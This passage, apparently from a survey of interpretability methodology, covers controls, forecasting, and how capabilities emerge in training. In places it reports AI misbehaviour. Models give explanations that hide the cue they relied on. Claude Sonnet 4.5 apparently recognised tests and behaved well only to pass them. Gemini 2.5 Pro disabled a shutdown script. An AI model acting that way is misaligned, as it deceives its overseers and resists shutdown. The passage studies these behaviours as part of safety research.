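To get answers with a known cause, Eftekharizadeh began each multiple-choice question with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked why they had chosen it, two of these models mentioned the expert in less than 2 per cent of cases, and the third in 6.4 per cent.

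Even if an explanation never mentions the cue, the model could have used it while composing the explanation. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for three kinds of evidence inside the models and used a separate control for each.

One method looked for a small set of components that carried the cue's effect on the explanation. The best components had 1.85 times the effect of randomly chosen components of the same type in the same layers, below the study's threshold of 2.

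Another method copied activations from the model's pass over the question into its pass over the explanation, which moved the output by 0.194. Copying activations from a version of the question in which the expert had chosen a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost all the effect came from inserting foreign activations, whatever cue they carried. Without this control, the first result would have looked like evidence that the activations carried the cue.

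The main method fitted directions in the activations that represented which option the expert had chosen. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95 per cent of the relevant variation on new questions. Erasing the cue's direction moved the output 0.28 per cent as much as changing the cue itself would. Though tiny, this was the largest cue effect in the study and was statistically distinguishable from zero.

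Eftekharizadeh compared the cue's direction with two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the general spread of the model's activations, and the cue's direction beat it in all three seeds. The other came from the same fitting procedure, run with scrambled labels for the expert's choices. Directions fitted to the scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

The random direction tests whether a typical direction would work as well, while the scrambled direction tests whether the fitting procedure produces directions that affect the output for reasons unrelated to the cue. A researcher using only the random direction would have reported a success. The scrambled control is imperfect because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares, but the edits were similar enough in size that size doesn't explain the result.

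A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed. When Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activations along the cue's direction with its value under a different cue, the effect exceeded both controls in every seed. But this replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did, and about twelve times as much as the random one. A bigger edit might well have a bigger effect whatever it represents. In all four models, changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer that the model was explaining, so an effect could have come from either change.

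### Why a failed control means "not established"

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the study has not established that Llama-3.2-3B uses the cue when it explains itself. The model could still carry the cue in a non-linear form, through components that the study didn't examine, or at a different position in the text. The scrambled directions also left 24 to 39 per cent of the effect unexplained, though this was too little to meet the study's standard.

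Mayo's second condition also applies to negative claims. The claim that "the explanation doesn't use the cue" passes a severe test only if the experiment would probably have detected the cue being used if it was. An experiment that examines one direction at one position would miss most of the routes by which the cue could be used.

A failed control can still support a narrower negative claim. In the smallest of the three main models, erasing the cue's direction changed the output by between −0.3 and +0.3 per cent of the effect of changing the cue, with 95 per cent confidence. This is good evidence that erasing this direction at this position does not substantially affect the output, but it does not rule out an effect from erasing other directions.

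The same reasoning applies to the probes on BERT. Their success on film reviews was not evidence that BERT had learned to represent mood, because probes on random networks did at least as well. BERT may still represent mood, but this comparison doesn't settle whether it does.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A control is much less useful if the researcher can keep changing the experiment until the result beats it. Eftekharizadeh therefore divided the questions into three groups. The first was for developing the methods, the second for settling the remaining choices, such as which layer to alter, and the third for a single final test with rules fixed beforehand.

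Testing on a final group of questions kept the study from reporting an effect that did not recur. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue's direction had an effect of +0.18 per cent on the second group, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and neither control had a clear effect. On the final group, the estimate was −0.06 per cent and the interval included zero.

Researchers can go further with *preregistration*, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. For example, He et al. registered the number of interventions they expected each of their claims to need. But Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration doesn't make it easier to judge severity in Mayo's sense if researchers are allowed to depart from the plan. Each departure raises the rate of false positives by an unknown amount, so readers can no longer tell how likely a false hypothesis was to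 pass.

That is a good objection to assuming that a preregistered study is a severe test whatever happened afterwards. The objection is weaker when researchers make their changes before using the final data. Eftekharizadeh abandoned two methods during development, but did not use the final test questions to make those decisions.

Some statisticians hold that the researcher's plans should not affect the evidence. They measure evidence with a *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. On this view, a head's score means the same whether the researcher chose the head in advance or found it by searching through 144. Mayo replies that a search makes it easy to find some hypothesis that fits well, and the Bayes factor doesn't account for this. She quotes the statistician George Barnard, who said that there is always a rival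 hypothesis on which things "just had to turn out the way they actually did".

A Bayesian can answer that a claim about a head nobody had reason to suspect should start with a low probability, so it needs a high Bayes factor to become credible. Both sides have reason to want a fresh test, because if the head passes again on new sentences, with no further searching, the original search no longer matters much.

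### What controls cost

Méloux and colleagues argue that controls can require little computation, even for large models. Shuffling labels, rotating activations or randomising one block of layers doesn't require retraining the language model, and often needs at most one extra run on each input. Shi and colleagues report that their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

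Sparse autoencoders take more computation to test, because each null model needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each autoencoder, so 20 null models would take about 240 hours for a single layer. They trained three autoencoders of each kind instead. With three null models, the formula above cannot give a *p*-value below 1/4, so they used a standard test that can give smaller values by assuming that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Three autoencoders are too few to check that assumption, but enough to reveal a baseline that nearly matches the real method.

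Researchers who are still looking for hypotheses can reasonably skip most of these controls, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work. But their exemption doesn't cover engineers who care only whether a method is useful. If a feature seems to help detect harmful requests, for example, an engineer still needs to know whether a random direction would have helped as much.

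## Predicting what has not yet been observed

Control models help researchers judge results they already have. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict results that nobody has seen. The *predictive richness* of an explanation is the number, variety and riskiness of the new predictions that follow from it.

Suppose a researcher predicts that head 10.0 of GPT-2 small will attend to the right name in another thousand sentences from Wang and colleagues' templates. These predictions are nearly identical, and someone with a mistaken idea of what the head does could easily get them right. Predicting what the head does in news articles, or in sentences with four names, would add variety. A prediction is risky if checking it would severely test the explanation.

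### Prediction and accommodation

Researchers *accommodate* a known result when they shape their explanation to fit it. They *predict* a result when they did not use it to build the explanation, even if other people already knew it. In 1915, Einstein used general relativity to calculate the discrepancy between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory, which astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. The result was still strong evidence because his theory had no adjustable number that he could have set to produce the right answer.

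Testing an explanation on new observations matters most when researchers have fitted it to data, because an explanation with enough adjustable parts will fit almost anything. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for activations in a language model that predict whether its answer is right. Activations in many parts of the model worked on inputs like those used to fit the method, so scores on those inputs could not show which would also work on inputs of a different kind. Only a few did, and these were the ones that also affected the answer when the researchers changed them.

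(In machine learning, "prediction" usually just means a model's output. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from a scientific prediction, which specifies what should happen under given conditions and counts against our understanding if it doesn't.)

### Which auxiliary moves?

English speakers form a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "does", to the front, so "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (Linzen, 2018) explains that a learner who has seen only simple examples could conclude either that the first auxiliary moves or that the main clause's auxiliary moves. Children may never hear a sentence that distinguishes the two rules, which led some linguists to propose that children are born considering only rules based on sentence structure.

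A relative clause distinguishes the rules only if it comes before the main auxiliary. The table shows which word each rule would move to the front. The last column adds a cruder rule that skips any auxiliary directly after "who" or "that" and moves the next one.

| Sentence | First auxiliary | Main-clause auxiliary | Cruder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| My dog does like the ravens that do dance | Does | Does | Does |
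| My dog who doesn't sing does dance | Doesn't | Does | Does |
| My dog that the ravens do like does dance | Do | Does | Do |

A model trained on sentences like "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" could be following any of the three rules. If it begins the question about the dog who doesn't sing with "Does", it isn't moving the first auxiliary, but it might still be using the cruder rule. Finding out would require testing it on a sentence like the one about the dog that the ravens do like.

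A model can also pass a behavioural test for a trivial reason. Linzen describes a network that preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" A model that predicts each word from only the previous one has the same preference, because "who is" is more common than "who crying".

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, avoided this problem by scoring only the first word of the question. That word immediately follows a fixed marker, so a model that used only the previous token would make the same prediction for every sentence. They studied 79 small transformers that differed essentially only in their random seeds. All 79 were perfect on sentences that fit both rules. On sentences that distinguish the rules, some models mostly moved the first auxiliary and others mostly moved the main one.

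The researchers then tried to forecast each model's choice from its attention on familiar sentences alone. In 59 models, a head in the first three layers reliably directed more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary just before the question began. About 76 per cent of these models favoured the main auxiliary on the new sentences, accounting for 85 per cent of all the models that did. These percentages imply that a forecast based on the head would be right for 57 of the 79 models, which is only slightly better than the 53 that would be right by always guessing "main auxiliary".

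It is also unclear why the head is informative. In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is always the first one too, so the head's attention fits either rule. Li and colleagues could connect it with the main-auxiliary rule only because they had many similar models whose behaviour they could check. Ablating these heads changed the models' choices by less than one percentage point on average, so although the heads indicate the rule, they probably don't carry it out.

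Running the model on a sentence a researcher has already thought of is quicker and more reliable than studying the model's heads. Mechanistic findings are more useful for suggesting which sentences to try. For example, finding a head that checks the word before each auxiliary would give a researcher reason to suspect the cruder rule and test for it with "the dog that the ravens do like".

### Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

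Li and colleagues' larger experiment used 270 transformers that classified strings of brackets. In the training data, every string either was properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The researchers found out which method each model used by showing it strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't properly nested.

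Some attention heads tracked the positions at which a string breaks the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those that had a head doing this on familiar strings went on to reject most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. But about a third of the models that rejected most of the unfamiliar strings had no such head.

The researchers compared this forecast with one that used only the models' settings (number of layers, number of heads and amount of weight decay). They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On new models with familiar settings, the forecast from settings scored 0.95 and the forecast from the heads scored 0.85. Examining the heads helped only when the new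 models had a combination of layer count and weight decay that was missing from the data used to fit the forecasts.

Eighteen one-layer models accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one, which neither candidate rule would have predicted. They could not have been using this first-bracket rule on familiar strings. None of the one-layer models had a head that tracked nesting, so a researcher could have predicted that these 18 would not follow the nesting rule, but not what they would do instead.

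Huang and colleagues forecast whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer individual questions correctly. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, they located the activations that carry the position of the right name. They then copied these activations from a new sentence into several sentences they knew the model got right. They predicted that the model would answer the new sentence correctly if its answers to the other sentences switched to the name in the copied position.

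This method outperformed the other methods compared on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar input. The table includes one of the two exceptions. The outside forecasts use the models' training settings for the bracket tasks and Llama's probabilities for its own answers for the other tasks.

| Task | Best forecast from inside (AUROC) | Best forecast from outside (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, familiar settings | 0.88 | 0.95 |
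| Brackets, new settings | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Mary and John, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.77 |
| Judging whether a price is in a range, new currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Following instructions, longer prompts | 0.86 | 0.93 |

On the price task, the score of 0.86 depended on knowing how to read the model's answers. A version of the method that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.62, no better than the model's confidence. On multiple-choice questions of a familiar kind, confidence scored slightly higher than copying activations (0.81 versus 0.79). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions cover many subjects and researchers know little about their shared mechanism.

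Their forecasts are less ambitious than Li and colleagues' in one respect, because the method has to run the model on each new input before forecasting the answer. So it can flag a doubtful answer but can't identify beforehand which kinds of question will produce one.

More recent work has tried harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants receive a mathematical olympiad problem and a model that solves it, and must judge whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes, for instance when a triangle has different side lengths. In preliminary tests on one model, a simple probe was right 58 per cent of the time (plus or minus 7.5 points), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier using the model's confidence as it reasoned reached 69 per cent.

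Forecasts based only on a model's behaviour can be good when researchers have enough records of it. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted which tasks a model would fail by finding the model with the most similar record on other tasks. This method scored an average of 0.88 across 17 models. A related method scored at least 0.947 on each of six widely tested commercial models, but only 0.51 on Yi-34B, an older model with sparse records. Evidence from inside a model has more to add when few people have tested that model.

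A probe can also give earlier warning than a simple rule. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared the two for detecting when a model's response goes wrong. On the language model Apertus, a rule that checked for repeated phrases separated failed responses from good ones almost perfectly (0.997, compared with 0.999 for a probe). But the probe's alarm typically came about 250 tokens before the failure began, while the rule's came about 70 tokens after.

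### Predicting the effect of an edit

If a head carries out a rule, disabling the head should make the model follow the rule less. In the bracket models, this prediction held for one kind of nesting head and failed for another. Some heads always attended to the positions that break the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less after their attention was flattened. Other heads attended to different positions depending on the last bracket. Models with these heads followed the rule *more* after their attention was flattened, even though having them was just as good a sign that a model would follow the rule.

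Experiments on familiar strings would not have revealed this. Flattening attention reduced accuracy on them by 0.6 per cent on average, and the accuracy a model lost on them correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate for the flattened attention on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

Results from larger models are mixed too. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe detected a property accurately, but pushing activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. In another study they cite, ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test inputs, but the circuit was brittle on other inputs.

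A more successful prediction concerned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. One explanation was that it had recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. If so, weakening its ability to recognise tests should make it behave worse. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This supports the explanation as long as subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size doesn't have a similar effect.

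The DeepMind team made a similarly successful prediction without looking inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The researchers predicted that a clearer instruction would stop this behavior. When they told the model that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

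### Inputs designed to make a model fail

A researcher who knows how a model works should be able to construct inputs that it will get wrong. Biderman and colleagues recommend inputs on which the proposed mechanism would still work but competing shortcuts would not. Wang and colleagues tried to make a model fail by adding a second "Mary" to the input.

Li and colleagues cite a more recent example, from a 2026 study by Gurnee and others of how a language model performs a counting task. Gurnee's team inspected the model's attention, proposed a specific way it could go wrong, and confirmed the proposal by building a kind of visual illusion.

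However, people can often construct failures without any evidence from inside the model. Štefánik and colleagues wrote short programs that solve olympiad problems, then used them to generate variants with known answers. These variants systematically misled several strong models, including GPT-5.2. A constructed failure is therefore better evidence for a mechanism when the explanation predicts *which* wrong answer the model will give, or when ordinary variations of the problem rarely cause failures.

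Knowing about a shortcut in the training data isn't enough to predict that a model will use it. Lee and colleagues discuss datasets in which models must judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often guess the answer from just one of them. But later research found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on this shortcut, so inputs designed to exploit it might not have worked.

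Computers can also search for inputs that refute an explanation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) used a small network as a stand-in for a circuit, then had a solver either prove that a simple program matched the stand-in or produce a counterexample. In a task involving quotation marks, a counterexample ruled out a family of programs built from counters, switches and similar parts. Another kind of program might still match. The result applies to the original circuit only if the stand-in copies it accurately.

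### Rebuilding a component from its explanation

Someone who understands a component completely should be able to replace it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Curve Circuits* (2021), which studied neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They worked out how the network builds curve detectors from simpler detectors of lines and edges, then set the weights of a new network by hand to do the same. The artificial neurons responded to computer-generated curves of various sizes and angles roughly as the originals did. This is strong evidence that the main idea was right, but it doesn't show that the rest of InceptionV1 would work as well with the replacements.

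In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of which tokens an attention head attends to and had it write a short Python program to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They then replaced the real heads' attention patterns with the programs' patterns in the model being studied, starting with the heads that the programs matched best and leaving the rest of each head unchanged. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was as low as 16 per cent.

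That figure means little without a comparison to deleting the heads, which requires no explanation of what they do. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-3B, deletion always increased perplexity more than substitution did. In TinyLlama, another language model, the two had indistinguishable effects on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On multiple-choice tests of reasoning, substitution was hardly better than deletion until this had been done to about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. Many of the heads that were easiest to imitate attend mostly to the first token and contribute little to the model's performance.

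Replacing heads with programs from a different category did much more harm than deleting them. When Hayes and colleagues tried this, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. The categories therefore capture something real about the heads. But the program written for a particular GPT-2 head was the best available match for it only about 4 per cent of the time, which suggests that the language model that wrote the programs often failed to describe the particular head it was given.

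### Is usefulness the proper test?

In late 2025, DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that researchers should instead judge their work by *proxy tasks*, which stand in for a larger safety goal and can be measured on today's models. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

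The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority partly because a prediction failed. It had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary probes, because people could understand what those classifiers were using, but they mostly did not. The team says it learned more from tests like this than from months of improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

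The disagreement with more traditional research is partly about emphasis. The team accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task, as long as understanding the phenomenon would serve the larger goal. It also approves of exercises in which researchers must discover a goal that someone has secretly trained into a model.

One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries by asking how they would be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what people would do with mechanics. The post had already addressed a similar objection. The team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of this research to support, but the team expects it to attract more people than its value justifies.

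*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against judging interpretability by whether a chosen score improves. A tool can be useful even when the explanation behind it is false. In the bracket models, for example, looking for either kind of nesting head could help someone find models that follow the nesting rule. But someone who strengthened those heads to make a model follow the rule more reliably might make it less reliable, because one kind works against the rule.

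Li and colleagues defend such forecasts on the basis of *instrumentalism*, the view that science should aim to predict observations and need not show that its theoretical entities are real. They note that geneticists also rely on correlations, such as one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. A correlation can be enough for forecasting, but it doesn't justify an edit.

The meaning of a useful measurement can also depend on whether the explanation is true. If the direction subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents only awareness of being tested, the 8 per cent figure is a reasonable estimate of how the model would behave without that awareness. If the direction also represents some of the model's general caution, the figure is too high. Either way, the edit would have shown that the original result of zero could not be trusted.

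The DeepMind team recognises that success on a proxy can mislead, as with a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about their intention to lie. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the real goal, and to test on different inputs. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers also need to state the causal assumptions under which success should carry over. These assumptions are especially important for DeepMind's work, because the team expects the future models it cares about to differ in important ways from any it can test now.

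## Describing how a capability develops during training

Before researchers can explain why training produced a capability, they have to describe how it developed. They may say that it appeared at a certain step, appeared suddenly, or came before another capability, or that training went through stages. Any of these descriptions could be wrong, in which case researchers would be trying to explain something that didn't happen.

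### What has to be fixed

The truth of the claim "Pythia suddenly learned to choose the right name at around step 3,000" depends partly on the measure and the threshold. A model may prefer "Mary" to "John" long before "Mary" becomes the most likely next token, so these two thresholds can give different training steps for when the model learned to choose the name.

Researchers can date a new ability only as precisely as the spacing between checkpoints allows. If an ability is missing at step 8,000 and present at the next checkpoint, at step 9,000, it may have appeared within ten steps or developed steadily over all 1,000. With Pythia's checkpoints, "suddenly" can therefore only mean roughly "within 1,000 steps", or 0.7 per cent of training.

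A claim about Pythia models in general also needs training runs with several random seeds. Even if a model acquires an ability in all ten runs, the true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent, because at that rate all ten runs would still succeed about one time in twenty.

With these choices, the claim might be that the average probability of the right name over 1,000 sentences rises from below 0.2 at one checkpoint to above 0.6 at the next, in at least eight of ten runs.

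Researchers should also check that each checkpoint comes from the training step on its label. *Lagged Coupling* reports that a widely copied set of checkpoints for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights contained identical weights under different step numbers. Anyone who relied on those files would have concluded that the model did not change between those steps.

### How a measure can create a jump

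Suppose a model has to produce a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. If accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the probability of getting the whole answer right rises from about 0.11 to 0.60.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
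|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Per-token accuracy improves by the same amount at each step, but most of the improvement in whole-answer accuracy comes in the last step. A small test exaggerates this effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model would probably get none of 100 test questions right, and would seem completely unable to do the task.

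In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported "emergent abilities" had arisen this way. Researchers used the term for abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, where the smaller models gave no warning of the jump. (The dispute was about models of different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same for checkpoints of one model.)

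More than 92 per cent of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two measures. One required the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other required the model to give the right option the highest probability. The figure would be less striking if most of the tests used those two measures anyway.

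Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. They rescored the answers that GPT-3 models of several sizes had given to arithmetic problems, counting the wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. The same answers now showed a smooth improvement with model size instead of a jump. When they kept the strict measure but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain an ability suddenly by counting a success only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

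They added that BIG-Bench offers many opportunities for a jump to appear by luck. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 families of models, there are roughly 88,000 combinations to look through. (The paper gives the total as about a million, which seems to be a slip.)

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does not make the strict measure a bad one, because anyone who uses a model's sums needs the whole answer to be right. For that person, the jump from 0.11 to 0.60 is real, but it does not show that something changed suddenly inside the network. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not claim that language models never acquire abilities suddenly.

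### Jumps on smoother measures

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought this work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. In reply to the work, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions during training. It used two continuous measures, the probability the models gave the right option and a squared-error score. Like accuracy, both began to improve noticeably only once the loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level.

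A continuous measure can also make a change look more abrupt than it is. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's rises steadily from −6 to 6 in steps of 2. The probability of the right answer then goes 0.002, 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98, 0.998. Most of the change falls in the middle, even though the gap between the logits grew at a constant rate. Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis can have a similar effect. The 64,000 steps after step 64,000 take up no more room than the 1,000 steps after step 1,000, so slow changes late in training look abrupt.

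Averaging over questions can create apparent jumps in performance or hide real ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that mixing easy and hard questions can produce an apparent threshold that disappears when each kind is plotted separately. Conversely, if a model makes a sudden switch from failure to success on each of 100 prompts, and these switches are spread evenly over 20,000 steps, its average accuracy will rise in a nearly straight line. Barez and colleagues describe a method that groups training examples by how the model's loss on them falls. The method found concepts that a model had learned abruptly with no visible sign in the overall loss.

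Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) go further and argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would look for a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability. Nobody has yet applied this standard to most of the 137 abilities on one well-known list.

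A model's performance may change suddenly even when the changes inside it are gradual. In one controlled experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, many attention heads gradually became better at continuing repeated sequences, and together they produced a sharp change in the model's performance.

### The same ability at different times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They tested each task with a single prompt and dated the ability from the first checkpoint at which the model rated the correct next token most likely. One prompt was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number.

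Some of the smaller models never learned to finish the string, but at 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs learned to finish it. Larger models learned sooner on average, though runs that differed only in their seeds learned at very different times. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

This jump came with a change in attention. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model then recovered most of the missing performance. This is better evidence of an internal change than the curve alone, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers had picked those heads for raising the probability on the same prompt.

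The training step at which an ability appeared also varied from prompt to prompt within a single run, so Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt at a time. In the largest models, the heads that mattered most for different copying prompts had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for heads chosen at random. Some of the same heads were therefore used across prompts, but there may be no single step at which a model "learned to copy".

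Baherwani and colleagues set a demanding threshold, and most runs at about the size of GPT-2 small never learned to answer "Mary" by that standard. Dahiya and Blondin's finished Pythia model of similar size clearly favoured "Mary" over "John", but they compared only those two names. To save time, Baherwani and colleagues also assumed that a model never loses an ability once it has appeared. They checked this for their own tasks, but it isn't a safe assumption in general, since the preference for the right name in Dahiya and Blondin's model got worse before it got better.

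*PolyPythias* (2025) also compared ten runs at each of five sizes, and concluded that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. This result is compatible with the finding of random timing if the two studies measured different things. A score averaged over many questions can rise at about the same time in every run, even if the runs learn the individual questions in different orders.

### Success in two groups

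Training runs that differ only in their random seed can also produce models with different capabilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

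The two groups still appeared when the researchers scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so the grouping did not come from using a strict measure.

Suppose that 30 per cent of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 60 per cent do at the next size up (these numbers are invented). A researcher who trains one model of each size will find the ability only in the larger model 42 per cent of the time, and may then claim that the larger size "unlocked" it. In another 12 per cent of cases, only the smaller model will have the ability.

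The task seems to require a minimum model size. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and the group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that, so the size at which a single run first succeeds can be a poor estimate of the size the task requires.

Zhao and colleagues also found two groups in a pretrained language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, separately randomised the last attention layer and the output layer in each, and continued training the copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of copies scored nearly zero and the other scored at least 25 per cent. Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average, so learning to answer in the required format accounts for much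 of the difference. The experiment only roughly imitates repeated training, because the copies shared most of their starting weights.

Across the 80 copies, the losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so the split wasn't visible in them. A developer can't assume that two runs have the same abilities just because their losses match.

One training run is enough to show that a model of a certain kind *can* acquire an ability by a certain step. It also shows when that particular model acquired it, which may be all its developer needs to know. But it can't show that such models usually acquire the ability then, and comparing one small model with one large one can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs.

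### Progress during a plateau

An ability may be forming long before it shows in a model's answers. The best-studied example is *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. A network trained on some of the possible sums soon gets those right, but stays close to chance on the others for a long time before its accuracy on them rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

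In a 2023 study of such networks, recounted by Barez and colleagues, Nanda and others first worked out the finished network's algorithm, which adds numbers using trigonometric identities. They then used it to define *progress measures*, quantities calculated from the network's internals that change continuously as the mechanism forms. Applying these measures to earlier checkpoints, they found that the general method grew gradually throughout the plateau. Accuracy rose sharply when the network had completed that method, and the network then removed what it had used to memorise the sums.

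This revealed something new about the plateau, but the measures did not predict the jump in accuracy, because the researchers needed the finished network to define them and only then applied them to earlier checkpoints. To make a prediction, someone could use one run to choose a critical value of a measure, then track that measure in a run with a new seed and forecast when accuracy will rise. The forecast would fail if the new network learned a different algorithm or if the critical value varied between runs.

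Language models are a harder case because nobody has a complete account of the finished mechanism for most of their abilities. Barez and colleagues add that training a language model differs from these experiments in the amount of data and how many times the model is trained on it, and that nobody has shown that the numerical results apply to language models.

### The local learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics, offers a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. It concerns how much the weights can vary without making the network noticeably worse. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, roughly according to

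*V*(ε) ∝ ε<sup>λ</sup>

and λ is the *local learning coefficient*.

For example, if a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss is *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>, the permitted settings form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just *a*<sup>2</sup>, *b* can take any value, and the permitted settings form a strip with a width proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width by only a factor of 10. A lower coefficient means the solution constrains the weights less, so researchers treat it as simpler.

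In a real network, researchers have to estimate the coefficient λ by sampling weight settings near the current ones. When they track the estimate during training, its trend changes at the same time as known events, such as the formation of particular attention heads. According to Barez and colleagues, this evidence is largely retrospective, and nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition.

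Matching bends in a training curve to known events afterwards is a weak test because some matches will occur by chance. Suppose a Pythia run contains ten known events, well spaced, and a researcher counts a bend as a match if it falls within 1,000 steps of one. The matching windows cover about 14 per cent of training, so five bends placed at random would produce at least one match 53 per cent of the time. The test would be much stricter if the researcher first published the steps at which the bends occur and someone else then looked for changes in behaviour.

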